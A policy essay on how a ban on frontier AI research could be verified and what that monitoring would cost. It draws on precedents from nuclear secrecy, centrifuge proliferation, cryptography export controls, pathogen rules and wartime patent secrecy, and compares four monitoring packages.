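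Secrecy rules are also hard to explain to the people who must obey them. A 1950 article in Physics Today pointed out that nobody can accurately define what must stay secret without revealing some of it. In 1946 a group of physicists wrote a book on fission from the government's own published report and the open literature, and ran into trouble as soon as they sent it to a publisher (Physics Today). They believed any competent physicist could have collected the same facts. Reviewers of AI papers would often have to decide whether a clear summary of public methods is more dangerous than the sources it draws on.

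### The Progressive case

The doctrine came before a court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, factory visits and interviews. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. On 26 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish it. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and he considered wrongly allowing publication far more dangerous than wrongly blocking it.

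American courts almost never allow a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought Morland's case was different because the article was technical and Congress had expressly authorised such orders.

The order lasted less than six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the suit. The magazine then published Morland's article. Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court never had the chance to decide whether "born secret" is constitutional. Even a ruling might not have settled whether the government could restrict a newly invented training algorithm, because Morland had reconstructed information that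 the government already possessed.

The lawsuit also drew attention to the secret. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review in Physics Today, raises the possibility that officials leaked it themselves by trying to suppress Morland's drawings, since a government has little reason to go to court over a wrong diagram. An AI regulator would face the same problem whenever it withheld a paper whose title or author people knew. It could reduce the problem by also withholding some harmless papers, but that would be unfair to their authors and hard to defend in court.

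### The gas centrifuge

The gas centrifuge is the closest nuclear parallel to an algorithmic improvement, because it let a country do the same work in a much smaller plant. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb normally needs about 90%. The rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical but slightly heavier. During the war the United States separated much of its uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Its first diffusion plant, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was half a mile long. A centrifuge instead spins the gas in a tube so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall.

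American scientists tried centrifuges during the war but gave up because the machines kept breaking. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist whom the Soviet Union captured in 1945, helped develop a simpler one there. Its thin tube spins on a needle and a magnet steadies the top, so it has very little friction. The Soviet authorities let him leave in 1956 without his notes, and he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960.

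Centrifuges use far less electricity than diffusion. Enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment. Diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit and a modern centrifuge about 50, although early machines used more. Spread over a year, the work for one bomb would take about 1.4 megawatts by diffusion and 29 kilowatts by centrifuge. On the scale of the earlier table on data centres, this is like going from 1,400 H100s to 29. Even a small diffusion plant also needs thousands of stages, while a centrifuge plant can start small and grow.

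In 1960 the United States classified its own centrifuge work and asked West Germany and the Netherlands, where other teams were building machines, to do the same. Both governments agreed, but the restrictions came late. Zippe's report on his Virginia work was already public, and West Germany had sold Brazil three experimental centrifuges in the 1950s.

Classification kept centrifuge research out of journals, but the governments continued it. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to build centrifuge plants together, and their joint company, Urenco, became a major supplier of reactor fuel. The Soviet Union had opened industrial centrifuge plants in the 1960s, but Western intelligence apparently did not realise how far it had moved from diffusion until the late 1980s. Analysts watching the old Soviet diffusion sites had little chance of noticing that a better method was in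 use inside them.

The best-known leak came from inside the secret system. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor of the Urenco project in 1972. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan was producing weapons-grade uranium within about ten years, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

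Secrecy probably delayed poorer countries. Fifteen years passed between the 1960 classification and Khan's return, and some governments that wanted centrifuges spent many more years trying to build them. Secrecy did little to stop rich countries with good engineers. Several states developed centrifuges largely on their own, including Brazil, whose navy led the work.

Khan could steal an excellent centrifuge design because hundreds of engineers in three countries were legally improving it. A ban on AI research would have an advantage over the centrifuge controls, because if no government were allowed to improve training algorithms, a thief would find fewer new ones worth taking. This advantage would shrink if the parties let closed facilities continue controlled research, such as the alignment work that the halt depends on.

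In other ways a centrifuge is much easier to control than an algorithm. It needs special steel, precise bearings and unusual electrical equipment, and some of the best evidence against Khan's network came from its orders for parts. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge components to Libya, which gave up its programme soon afterwards. An algorithm needs no special equipment except chips, which a small project could buy legally before it had a forbidden method to run on them.

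Publication controls can do nothing about methods that are already public, and old methods can still be dangerous. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnets, an inefficient technique from the Second World War that the United States had long since abandoned and declassified. Analysts had looked mainly for newer technology. A violator of an AI ban could similarly return to a published approach that most researchers had given up, perhaps one that did badly only because nobody had tried it on modern chips.

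### When the secret is an algorithm

Cryptography has no equivalent of uranium. A cipher is an algorithm, and anyone with an ordinary computer can use or test one. Until the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, was almost alone in the field in America. When university researchers entered it, the government tried several ways to control what they published.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, which can ask for an order forbidding the inventor to disclose the invention. The order lasts a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. Scher and colleagues report that the government has placed hundreds of these orders on cryptographic inventions. In 1978 the NSA obtained orders against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and against a group in Seattle that had invented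 a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases reached the press, and officials lifted the orders within months. The act covers only people who apply for a patent, so it would miss most AI research, which appears in papers and code or stays inside companies.

The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the agency before publication. Davida was the only member to dissent. Many authors complied, and the agency could request changes but not require them. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software. Somebody gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and the government took no action against him. Like Breit's scheme in 1940, this one depended on goodwill, but there was no war to encourage cooperation.

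Some secrets lasted longer because only insiders knew them. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, invented the most widely used kind of public-key encryption four years before American academics published it. Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secret messages. The table compares this secret with other technical secrets.

| Secret | Who had it first | How others got it | Delay |
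|---|---|---|---|
| RSA public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1973 | American academics reinvented it in 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Israeli academics published it in 1990 | 16 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1951 | Soviet Union tested one in 1955 | 4 years |
| Zippe-type centrifuge | Classified in the West in 1960 | Khan took designs to Pakistan in 1975 | 15 years |

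These are well-known failures of secrecy, and secrets that have been kept would not appear in such a table. Still, all four delays are shorter than the multi-decade halt the MIRI team wants. The academics who reinvented the ciphers worked openly on public problems with many colleagues. Under a research ban, far fewer people would be working on such problems, so rediscovery might take longer unless AI systems did the research.

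Export rules were the government's strongest tool. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption software as a munition, so a programmer needed a licence to send it abroad or post it online. The State Department let people export a textbook with encryption code printed in it but refused a licence for a disk with the same code. In 1997 the makers of PGP, a popular encryption program, published the source code of version 5.0 in printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

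In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The district court ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had no firm deadline and an applicant who was refused could not go to court. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling as a precedent, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000 before the court decided. Later that year, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

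These cases suggest that Congress could more safely ban an activity, such as a training run, than the publication of a paper about it. Code falls in between because it both explains a method and carries it out. Model parameters look less like speech because nobody reads them, but somebody could still argue that releasing them communicates something. Any review system in the United States would be more likely to survive in court if it had short deadlines, written reasons and quick access to a judge. A treaty would not remove these constitutional limits, because a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override the Constitution's protections.

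The two main parties would therefore be in unequal positions. The Chinese government can order a journal or website to remove a paper without much risk of losing in court. The American government could promise Beijing to stop a publication and then be blocked by a judge. Under the draft, that would count as a failure to prevent forbidden research, even if nobody in Washington had tried to cheat. The parties could avoid some of these disputes by promising to prosecute and appeal instead of promising that no paper will ever appear.

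### Secrecy in the AI companies

AI companies have introduced much of this secrecy on their own, for commercial reasons. In 2023 OpenAI published almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, and the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers by six months. Companies have also started to restrict finished models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, as the founder of ControlAI recounted in *Persuasion*.

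This secrecy slows the spread of new methods a little. If the leading companies neither publish nor leak, Scher expects outsiders will have to rely on open-source work, which he guesses is several months behind. He thinks this would cause a delay at the start of a ban but would not provide continuing evidence of compliance. A secret training method is often small and easy to remember, which makes it hard to protect when its inventor changes jobs.

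Company secrecy would make it hard for inspectors to know which methods existed before the ban, and the approved list and the code reviews depend on that knowledge. Nuclear inspectors rarely face this problem. If a company submitted training code with an unfamiliar optimiser, inspectors could not tell whether the optimiser was a trade secret from 2026 or the product of forbidden research from 2029. Each company could avoid this by entering a hash of all its code in the signed ledger on the day the agreement took effect, and later using the hash to prove which methods it already had.

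Governments have begun to treat AI models as controlled goods. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

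The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said that officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls. It considered these bypasses minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the department had probably relied on a 2018 export law that lets it tell a company privately, by letter, that the company needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly.

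On 30 June the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The episode shows that a government can cut off access to a model overnight, at least when a single company runs it on its own servers. But the order did not restrict research, since Anthropic's American staff could have kept improving both models.

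The same law could get in the way of a ban. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. The MIRI draft would send Chinese inspectors to American companies. If Washington had put training code under export controls, or had made AI methods "born secret" like bomb designs, every conversation with those inspectors could be a crime. Congress would have to exempt the inspectors before they arrived and trust them with the methods it most wanted to keep from China.

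## What the monitoring would cost

A research ban would have drawbacks besides having to trust foreign inspectors with valuable methods. Researchers would lose privacy, taxpayers would pay for the monitoring staff, and patients and companies would lose some useful science. A government might also use its new powers against people who had nothing to do with AI research. Nobody has monitored AI research in this way, so the best evidence on how serious these drawbacks would be comes from American controls on dangerous pathogens, wartime inventions and scientists with ties to China.

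### Researchers' privacy and freedom

The heaviest burden would fall on the tens of thousands of people whom Scher considers relevant to frontier AI. Some of his measures would affect them little, such as a whistleblower channel, which he considers minimally invasive and which doesn't affect anyone who never uses it. Interviews, monitoring software and a ban on personal phones in offices would change how researchers work. Intelligence gathering would also intrude on their private lives, since agencies would talk to people close to them.

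Some of this monitoring may happen without a ban. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American agencies help AI companies adopt physical surveillance, closer monitoring of software and stricter separation of information to stop foreign spies. For staff at the largest laboratories, a ban would mainly let new people see the data and add the threat of prison. Academics, who are used to much less supervision, would notice a bigger change.

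Investigations also affect people who aren't accused of anything. From 2018 to 2022, the US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of university scientists for hiding links with China. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. About 72% didn't feel safe as researchers in the United States, 61% had thought about leaving, and 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. The respondents were volunteers, so frightened scientists may be overrepresented. But the team also found, from the affiliations printed on scientific papers, that a growing number of Chinese-born scientists were moving from the United States to China.

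*The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (Jia et al., 2024) measured how American scientists' output changed after the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists' foreign ties in 2018. It followed more than 100,000 scientists and compared those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive relative to the others, especially when the measure included the influence of their papers. Few of them were under investigation, so much of the loss probably came from caution. The pandemic may explain part of it, since it also disrupted work with China.

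These findings probably transfer well to an AI ban between the United States and China, because American investigators looking for a Chinese project would naturally suspect researchers with Chinese ties. Even a fairly accurate screening test would flag about a thousand innocent people in a population of 20,000. A medical scientist could reduce her risk by dropping a Chinese co-author, but an AI researcher would do so by leaving any subject close to the forbidden area, including much alignment research. Clear rules and quick rulings would reduce the fear, but Article VIII of the MIRI draft doesn't yet provide clear rules.

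### Useful science near the line

The draft encourages medical and other narrow uses of AI, so the loss in those fields would come from paperwork, delay and caution. American research on dangerous pathogens gives some idea of how large that loss would be. A 1996 law required health officials to list these organisms and control their transfer. After the 2001 anthrax mailings, Congress restricted access and strengthened oversight, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*.

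In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) examined the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. The number of papers per year rose, and so did the number of researchers entering the field. But the average number of anthrax papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Ebola papers per million dollars fell from 14 to 6, while the figures for the study's control stayed the same, according to Discover's *Study: Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5-6x More Expensive*. Each anthrax paper therefore cost about 5.7 times as much as before, and each Ebola paper about 2.3 times as much.

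The new rules may explain only part of the drop in papers per dollar. If the number of anthrax papers rose while that ratio fell 5.7-fold, funding must have grown more than 5.7-fold. A field that receives so much new money spends some of it on buildings and newcomers, so it would probably produce fewer papers per dollar even without the new rules.

If similar rules made alignment research as expensive, work that would otherwise take ten years would take between 23 and 57 years on the same budget. Since the halt is supposed to last until that research succeeds, the monitoring would prolong the halt. *Pathogen Security* cites a similar worry that the American rules might hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable.

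The increase would probably be smaller for AI. *Discover* attributed much of the cost to records of how laboratories transport, guard and use the organisms, and a computer can record code changes automatically. However, biologists can check a list of organisms to see whether the rules cover their work, while an AI researcher might have to wait for a ruling before starting a project.

Secrecy can also hinder later invention, because inventors can't build on work they can't read. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured this effect using American patent applications from the Second World War. From July 1940 the patent office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret, and at first they couldn't appeal. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. It cancelled most of them on 30 November 1945, so Gross could compare inventions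 that had been secret for years with others that had been secret for months.

Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1940. This estimate adjusts for the type of invention and for how often other inventors cited non-secret patents from the same years. The gap was clearest in patents filed three or four years after the original, then faded. Gross concludes that long secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but didn't permanently suppress the ideas.

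Firms that received many of the orders were also less likely to patent in the same field afterwards, and this lasted until at least 1960. The drop came mainly from small firms and firms without government contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks they more likely cut back their research, because large firms could have switched to trade secrets more easily, yet patenting fell more among small firms.

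He also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for technical terms that first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

The orders did keep inventions secret. New terms from the titles of secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only after 1945.

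A ban on AI research is meant to prevent a generation of inventions, but it does harm when officials withhold a method that would also have helped a hospital or a farm. Small companies would probably suffer most, since a large company can more easily wait and may have a government customer. The long shift in patenting also points to a problem when a ban ends. If five years of secrecy could steer firms away from a field for fifteen more, a halt of several decades might leave few people able to resume the research carefully.

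### Commercial and military secrets

Companies would bear much of the risk of leaks, and the most advanced companies would have the most to lose. Even if guards searched inspectors' bags, an inspector could memorize a training method and leave with it.

Nobody could legally use a stolen method in a large training run while the ban held, but if the ban collapsed, a rival could immediately use everything it had learned from inspections. American companies were about six months ahead when the MIRI team wrote its draft, so the United States would be giving up more than China. Inspections could also expose military secrets. The draft proposes fewer inspectors at sensitive sites, which would protect those secrets but weaken verification.

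Protecting companies from spies could also make inspection harder. IFP wants American agencies to help AI companies run operations that mislead industrial spies. If a company planted false research files, inspectors might mistake them for evidence of a violation, or the company might pass off a real violation as a decoy. The verification body would need to know in confidence which files were false, and it might leak that information too.

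### Money and staff

Staff would be one of the smaller costs. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, and has proposed a staff of 184. That is about $460,000 per person, including equipment and contracts. At the same rate, an international body of 2,000 people would cost about $900 million a year.

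The MIRI draft requires switching off clusters that inspectors can't check, which would soon cost more than paying the inspectors. A data centre with 10,000 H100s contains about $310 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. If the chips stay useful for five years, each month of shutdown wastes about $5 million, so sixteen months would waste as much as CAISI's proposed annual budget. Customers would also lose the service. These losses are a strong financial reason to develop the inspection tools before an agreement. IFP proposes prize competitions, a data centre designed from the start for verification, and a consortium of government and industry to test the tools.

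The larger economic loss would come from AI that nobody built. IFP mentions faster economic growth and new cures for diseases as possible benefits of continued progress. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some useful AI, though it would keep existing models and narrow applications in use. This loss is the hardest to estimate because it would fall mostly on future patients and customers, who wouldn't know what they had missed.

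### Powers that a government could misuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse a system that centralises AI infrastructure, monitors training and tracks researchers. Researchers are few, so tracking them would give a government limited power over society. Software that screens people's requests to AI models would give it more. An official who wanted to find critics of the government could add political topics to the software's list of forbidden research, and users would see no difference. Scher favours automated checks like this partly because they can protect privacy, but they would cover far more people than any interview programme.

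The MIRI team replies that unrestrained development carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. Whoever built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic, military and technological power. The builder would probably be a private company with little public oversight, and the team thinks between one and ten people might control it. A halt would give governments time to create institutions that could prevent this. The team also points out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication on nuclear weapons.

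Fist and Khan, who don't favour a ban, support part of this reply in *Should we pace AI self improvement*. They note that AI companies appear to use their best models for weeks or months before releasing them. If AI accelerated its own development, that delay could leave a company far ahead of everyone else in hacking or persuasion. They call the concern speculative, but point out that the United Fruit Company successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala without any such technology.

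The reply is weaker in other respects. It applies only if somebody makes superintelligence obedient, which the MIRI team thinks is unlikely to happen in time. If the team is right, the main danger of continued development is extinction, and the comparison between two kinds of tyranny matters less. The team also compares its agreement with an uncontrolled race, although a government could choose narrower rules. Existing surveillance shows that a democracy can adopt such powers, but not that they are harmless.

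The risk of abuse also grows with the length of the halt. If the chance of serious abuse were, for illustration, 2% a year, the chance over a thirty-year halt would be about 45%. Even a well-behaved government can't promise how its successors will use the system.

The wartime patent secrecy orders are a mixed precedent because the emergency power became permanent, but Congress also made it easier to control. Congress first gave the patent office this power near the end of the First World War. It renewed the power in 1940 because of the new war in Europe, and that version remained in force until 1952, seven years after the fighting ended. The Invention Secrecy Act, a peacetime law, then replaced it and still applies. The act requires orders to be renewed each year and provides a right of appeal. Officials now use the power much less. Between 2005 and 2015 they issued 1,171 orders for 5.8 million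 applications, or about one in 5,000.

### Safeguards

Automated checks that report only possible violations would keep most of a laboratory's work from inspectors, but false alarms would still expose some of it. If the checks wrongly flagged 50 code changes a day, inspectors would see about 12,500 permitted changes in a year of 250 working days. The laboratory's government could reduce this exposure by having its own expert examine each alarm first, but a dishonest government could then hide a real violation.

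A host-state observer at interviews would protect a researcher from foreign officials, but not from her own government if it wanted to punish her for her politics. She would be safer with a lawyer she chose, who could stop the interview and complain to a court, although this would help little in a country without independent courts.

Scher and colleagues also propose narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control. If American and Chinese officials both had to approve any change to the screening software, neither government could secretly redirect the international system. But Article IX gives each country its own domestic agency, which foreign officials wouldn't control, so a narrow mandate matters most there. The mandate could forbid the agency to use monitoring data for anything except enforcing the ban, require it to delete data it doesn't need for that, and end its powers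 after a few years unless the legislature renewed them. Each expiry date would give the other party reason to worry that the ban might lapse, though.

### Steering companies away from the riskiest research

IFP suggests a milder approach in its August 2026 report. The report responds to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways to pace automated AI research. Under IFP's proposal, the government would identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and chips to safer work, such as making models more reliable, strengthening defences against cyberattacks and diseases, or spreading existing AI to more users. CAISI would write non-binding guidelines in advance.

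In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. They therefore want measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, let existing AI keep spreading, and have few downsides if the danger turns out to be small. They also don't want the measures to penalise cautious companies or countries, or to create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. It would be hard to search for hidden projects without creating such a regulator.

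This is a conditional promise to stop rather than a ban, and capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today. Most researchers would notice no change before a company reached a threshold. The plan's weakness is detecting when that happens. IFP wants companies to publish how much computing power they use for experiments designed by AI systems and how often people review the systems' work, but it opposes requiring this by law. It would place CAISI staff inside companies, which would help the American government but give China no evidence. IFP also recommends extending the American lead over China. One reader of Fist and Khan's article objected that this seems to require the same research the plan is supposed to slow.

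### Four packages

A government could also combine the tools described so far into packages of increasing strength. The comparison assumes that the tools work about as well as their developers hope.

| Package | What it catches | What it misses | Who bears the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling compute limit, no research rules | Large training runs on known chips | New methods, hidden chips | Data centres at first, later universities and home users |
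| Limits on publication and funding only | Open academic work | Secret research in companies and states | Academics, journals, small firms |
| Monitoring of declared laboratories and chips | Most violations by known companies, and use of new methods on large declared clusters | Hidden projects, work on a few chips | Laboratory staff, chip owners, users of AI models |
| All of these plus searches for hidden projects | Some state projects and small groups as well | Tiny projects and theory that nobody reports | All of the above, and people who only look suspicious |

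The limit would not affect scientists at first, but because it falls threefold each year, it would drop below the computing power of a single H100 within three years. It suits a short pause, because a government that kept it longer would have to inspect far more people than a rule on research would affect.

Limits on publication and funding are the weakest way to verify a ban, because the companies with the most advanced methods already keep many of them secret. In the United States, these limits would also have to survive free-speech challenges. Gross's evidence suggests that the limits could keep new methods from small groups for a few years. The burden would fall on academics and small firms, who are less likely than the leading companies to build a dangerous system.

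Monitoring declared laboratories and chips provides the most benefit for how intrusive it is. It covers the companies that already have the skills and hardware, and most of the affected people work for a few known employers. One country could also begin alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that domestic rules would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. A domestic system would also avoid foreign inspectors and the leaks they might cause, but the Chinese government would have to trust the US government's assurance that it worked.

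Searching for hidden projects adds interception of private communications, undercover operations and inspections abroad. It is the only package that addresses secret state projects, though it would miss some of them. It also carries the greatest risk that governments will falsely accuse each other.

### Beliefs that would justify each package

Whether to search for hidden projects as well as monitor known companies depends on how likely a catastrophe is and who would cause it. Suppose the chance is 10%, and four fifths of it comes from known companies. Monitoring them perfectly would remove 8 percentage points, and searches for hidden projects could remove at most another 2. If the total chance were 1%, the searches would remove at most 0.2 points, and many people would not accept interception and informants for so small a reduction. Once the known companies had stopped, most of the remaining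 danger would come from hidden projects, so searches would become more valuable the longer a ban lasted.

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%, yet he opposes a pause.

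In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Lifland replies that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. Both consider the danger serious, and they disagree mainly about how long safety research needs.

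Someone who agrees with Amodei that companies can solve the safety problems has little reason to go beyond IFP's plan and some domestic monitoring. Someone who expects a solution within two or three years, perhaps because AI systems will do much of the alignment research, could choose a falling compute limit and leave scientists alone. The MIRI team doubts that relying on AI systems for this research would work, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy enough to try.

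Publication limits make most sense for someone who trusts the leading companies and mainly fears that terrorists or small states will copy their methods. Monitoring declared laboratories suits someone who believes that the known companies are the main danger and that rival governments would need years to replace them in secret.

Supporters of the full package must believe that the danger is large, that alignment could take decades, that a single hidden project could cause a catastrophe, and that searches would find enough of these projects to justify the intrusion. The MIRI team holds the first three beliefs, although it calls the difficulty of alignment uncertain and argues only that governments should prepare for a long halt. The fourth belief depends on detection rates that nobody has measured for AI, and the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years despite having thousands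 of employees.
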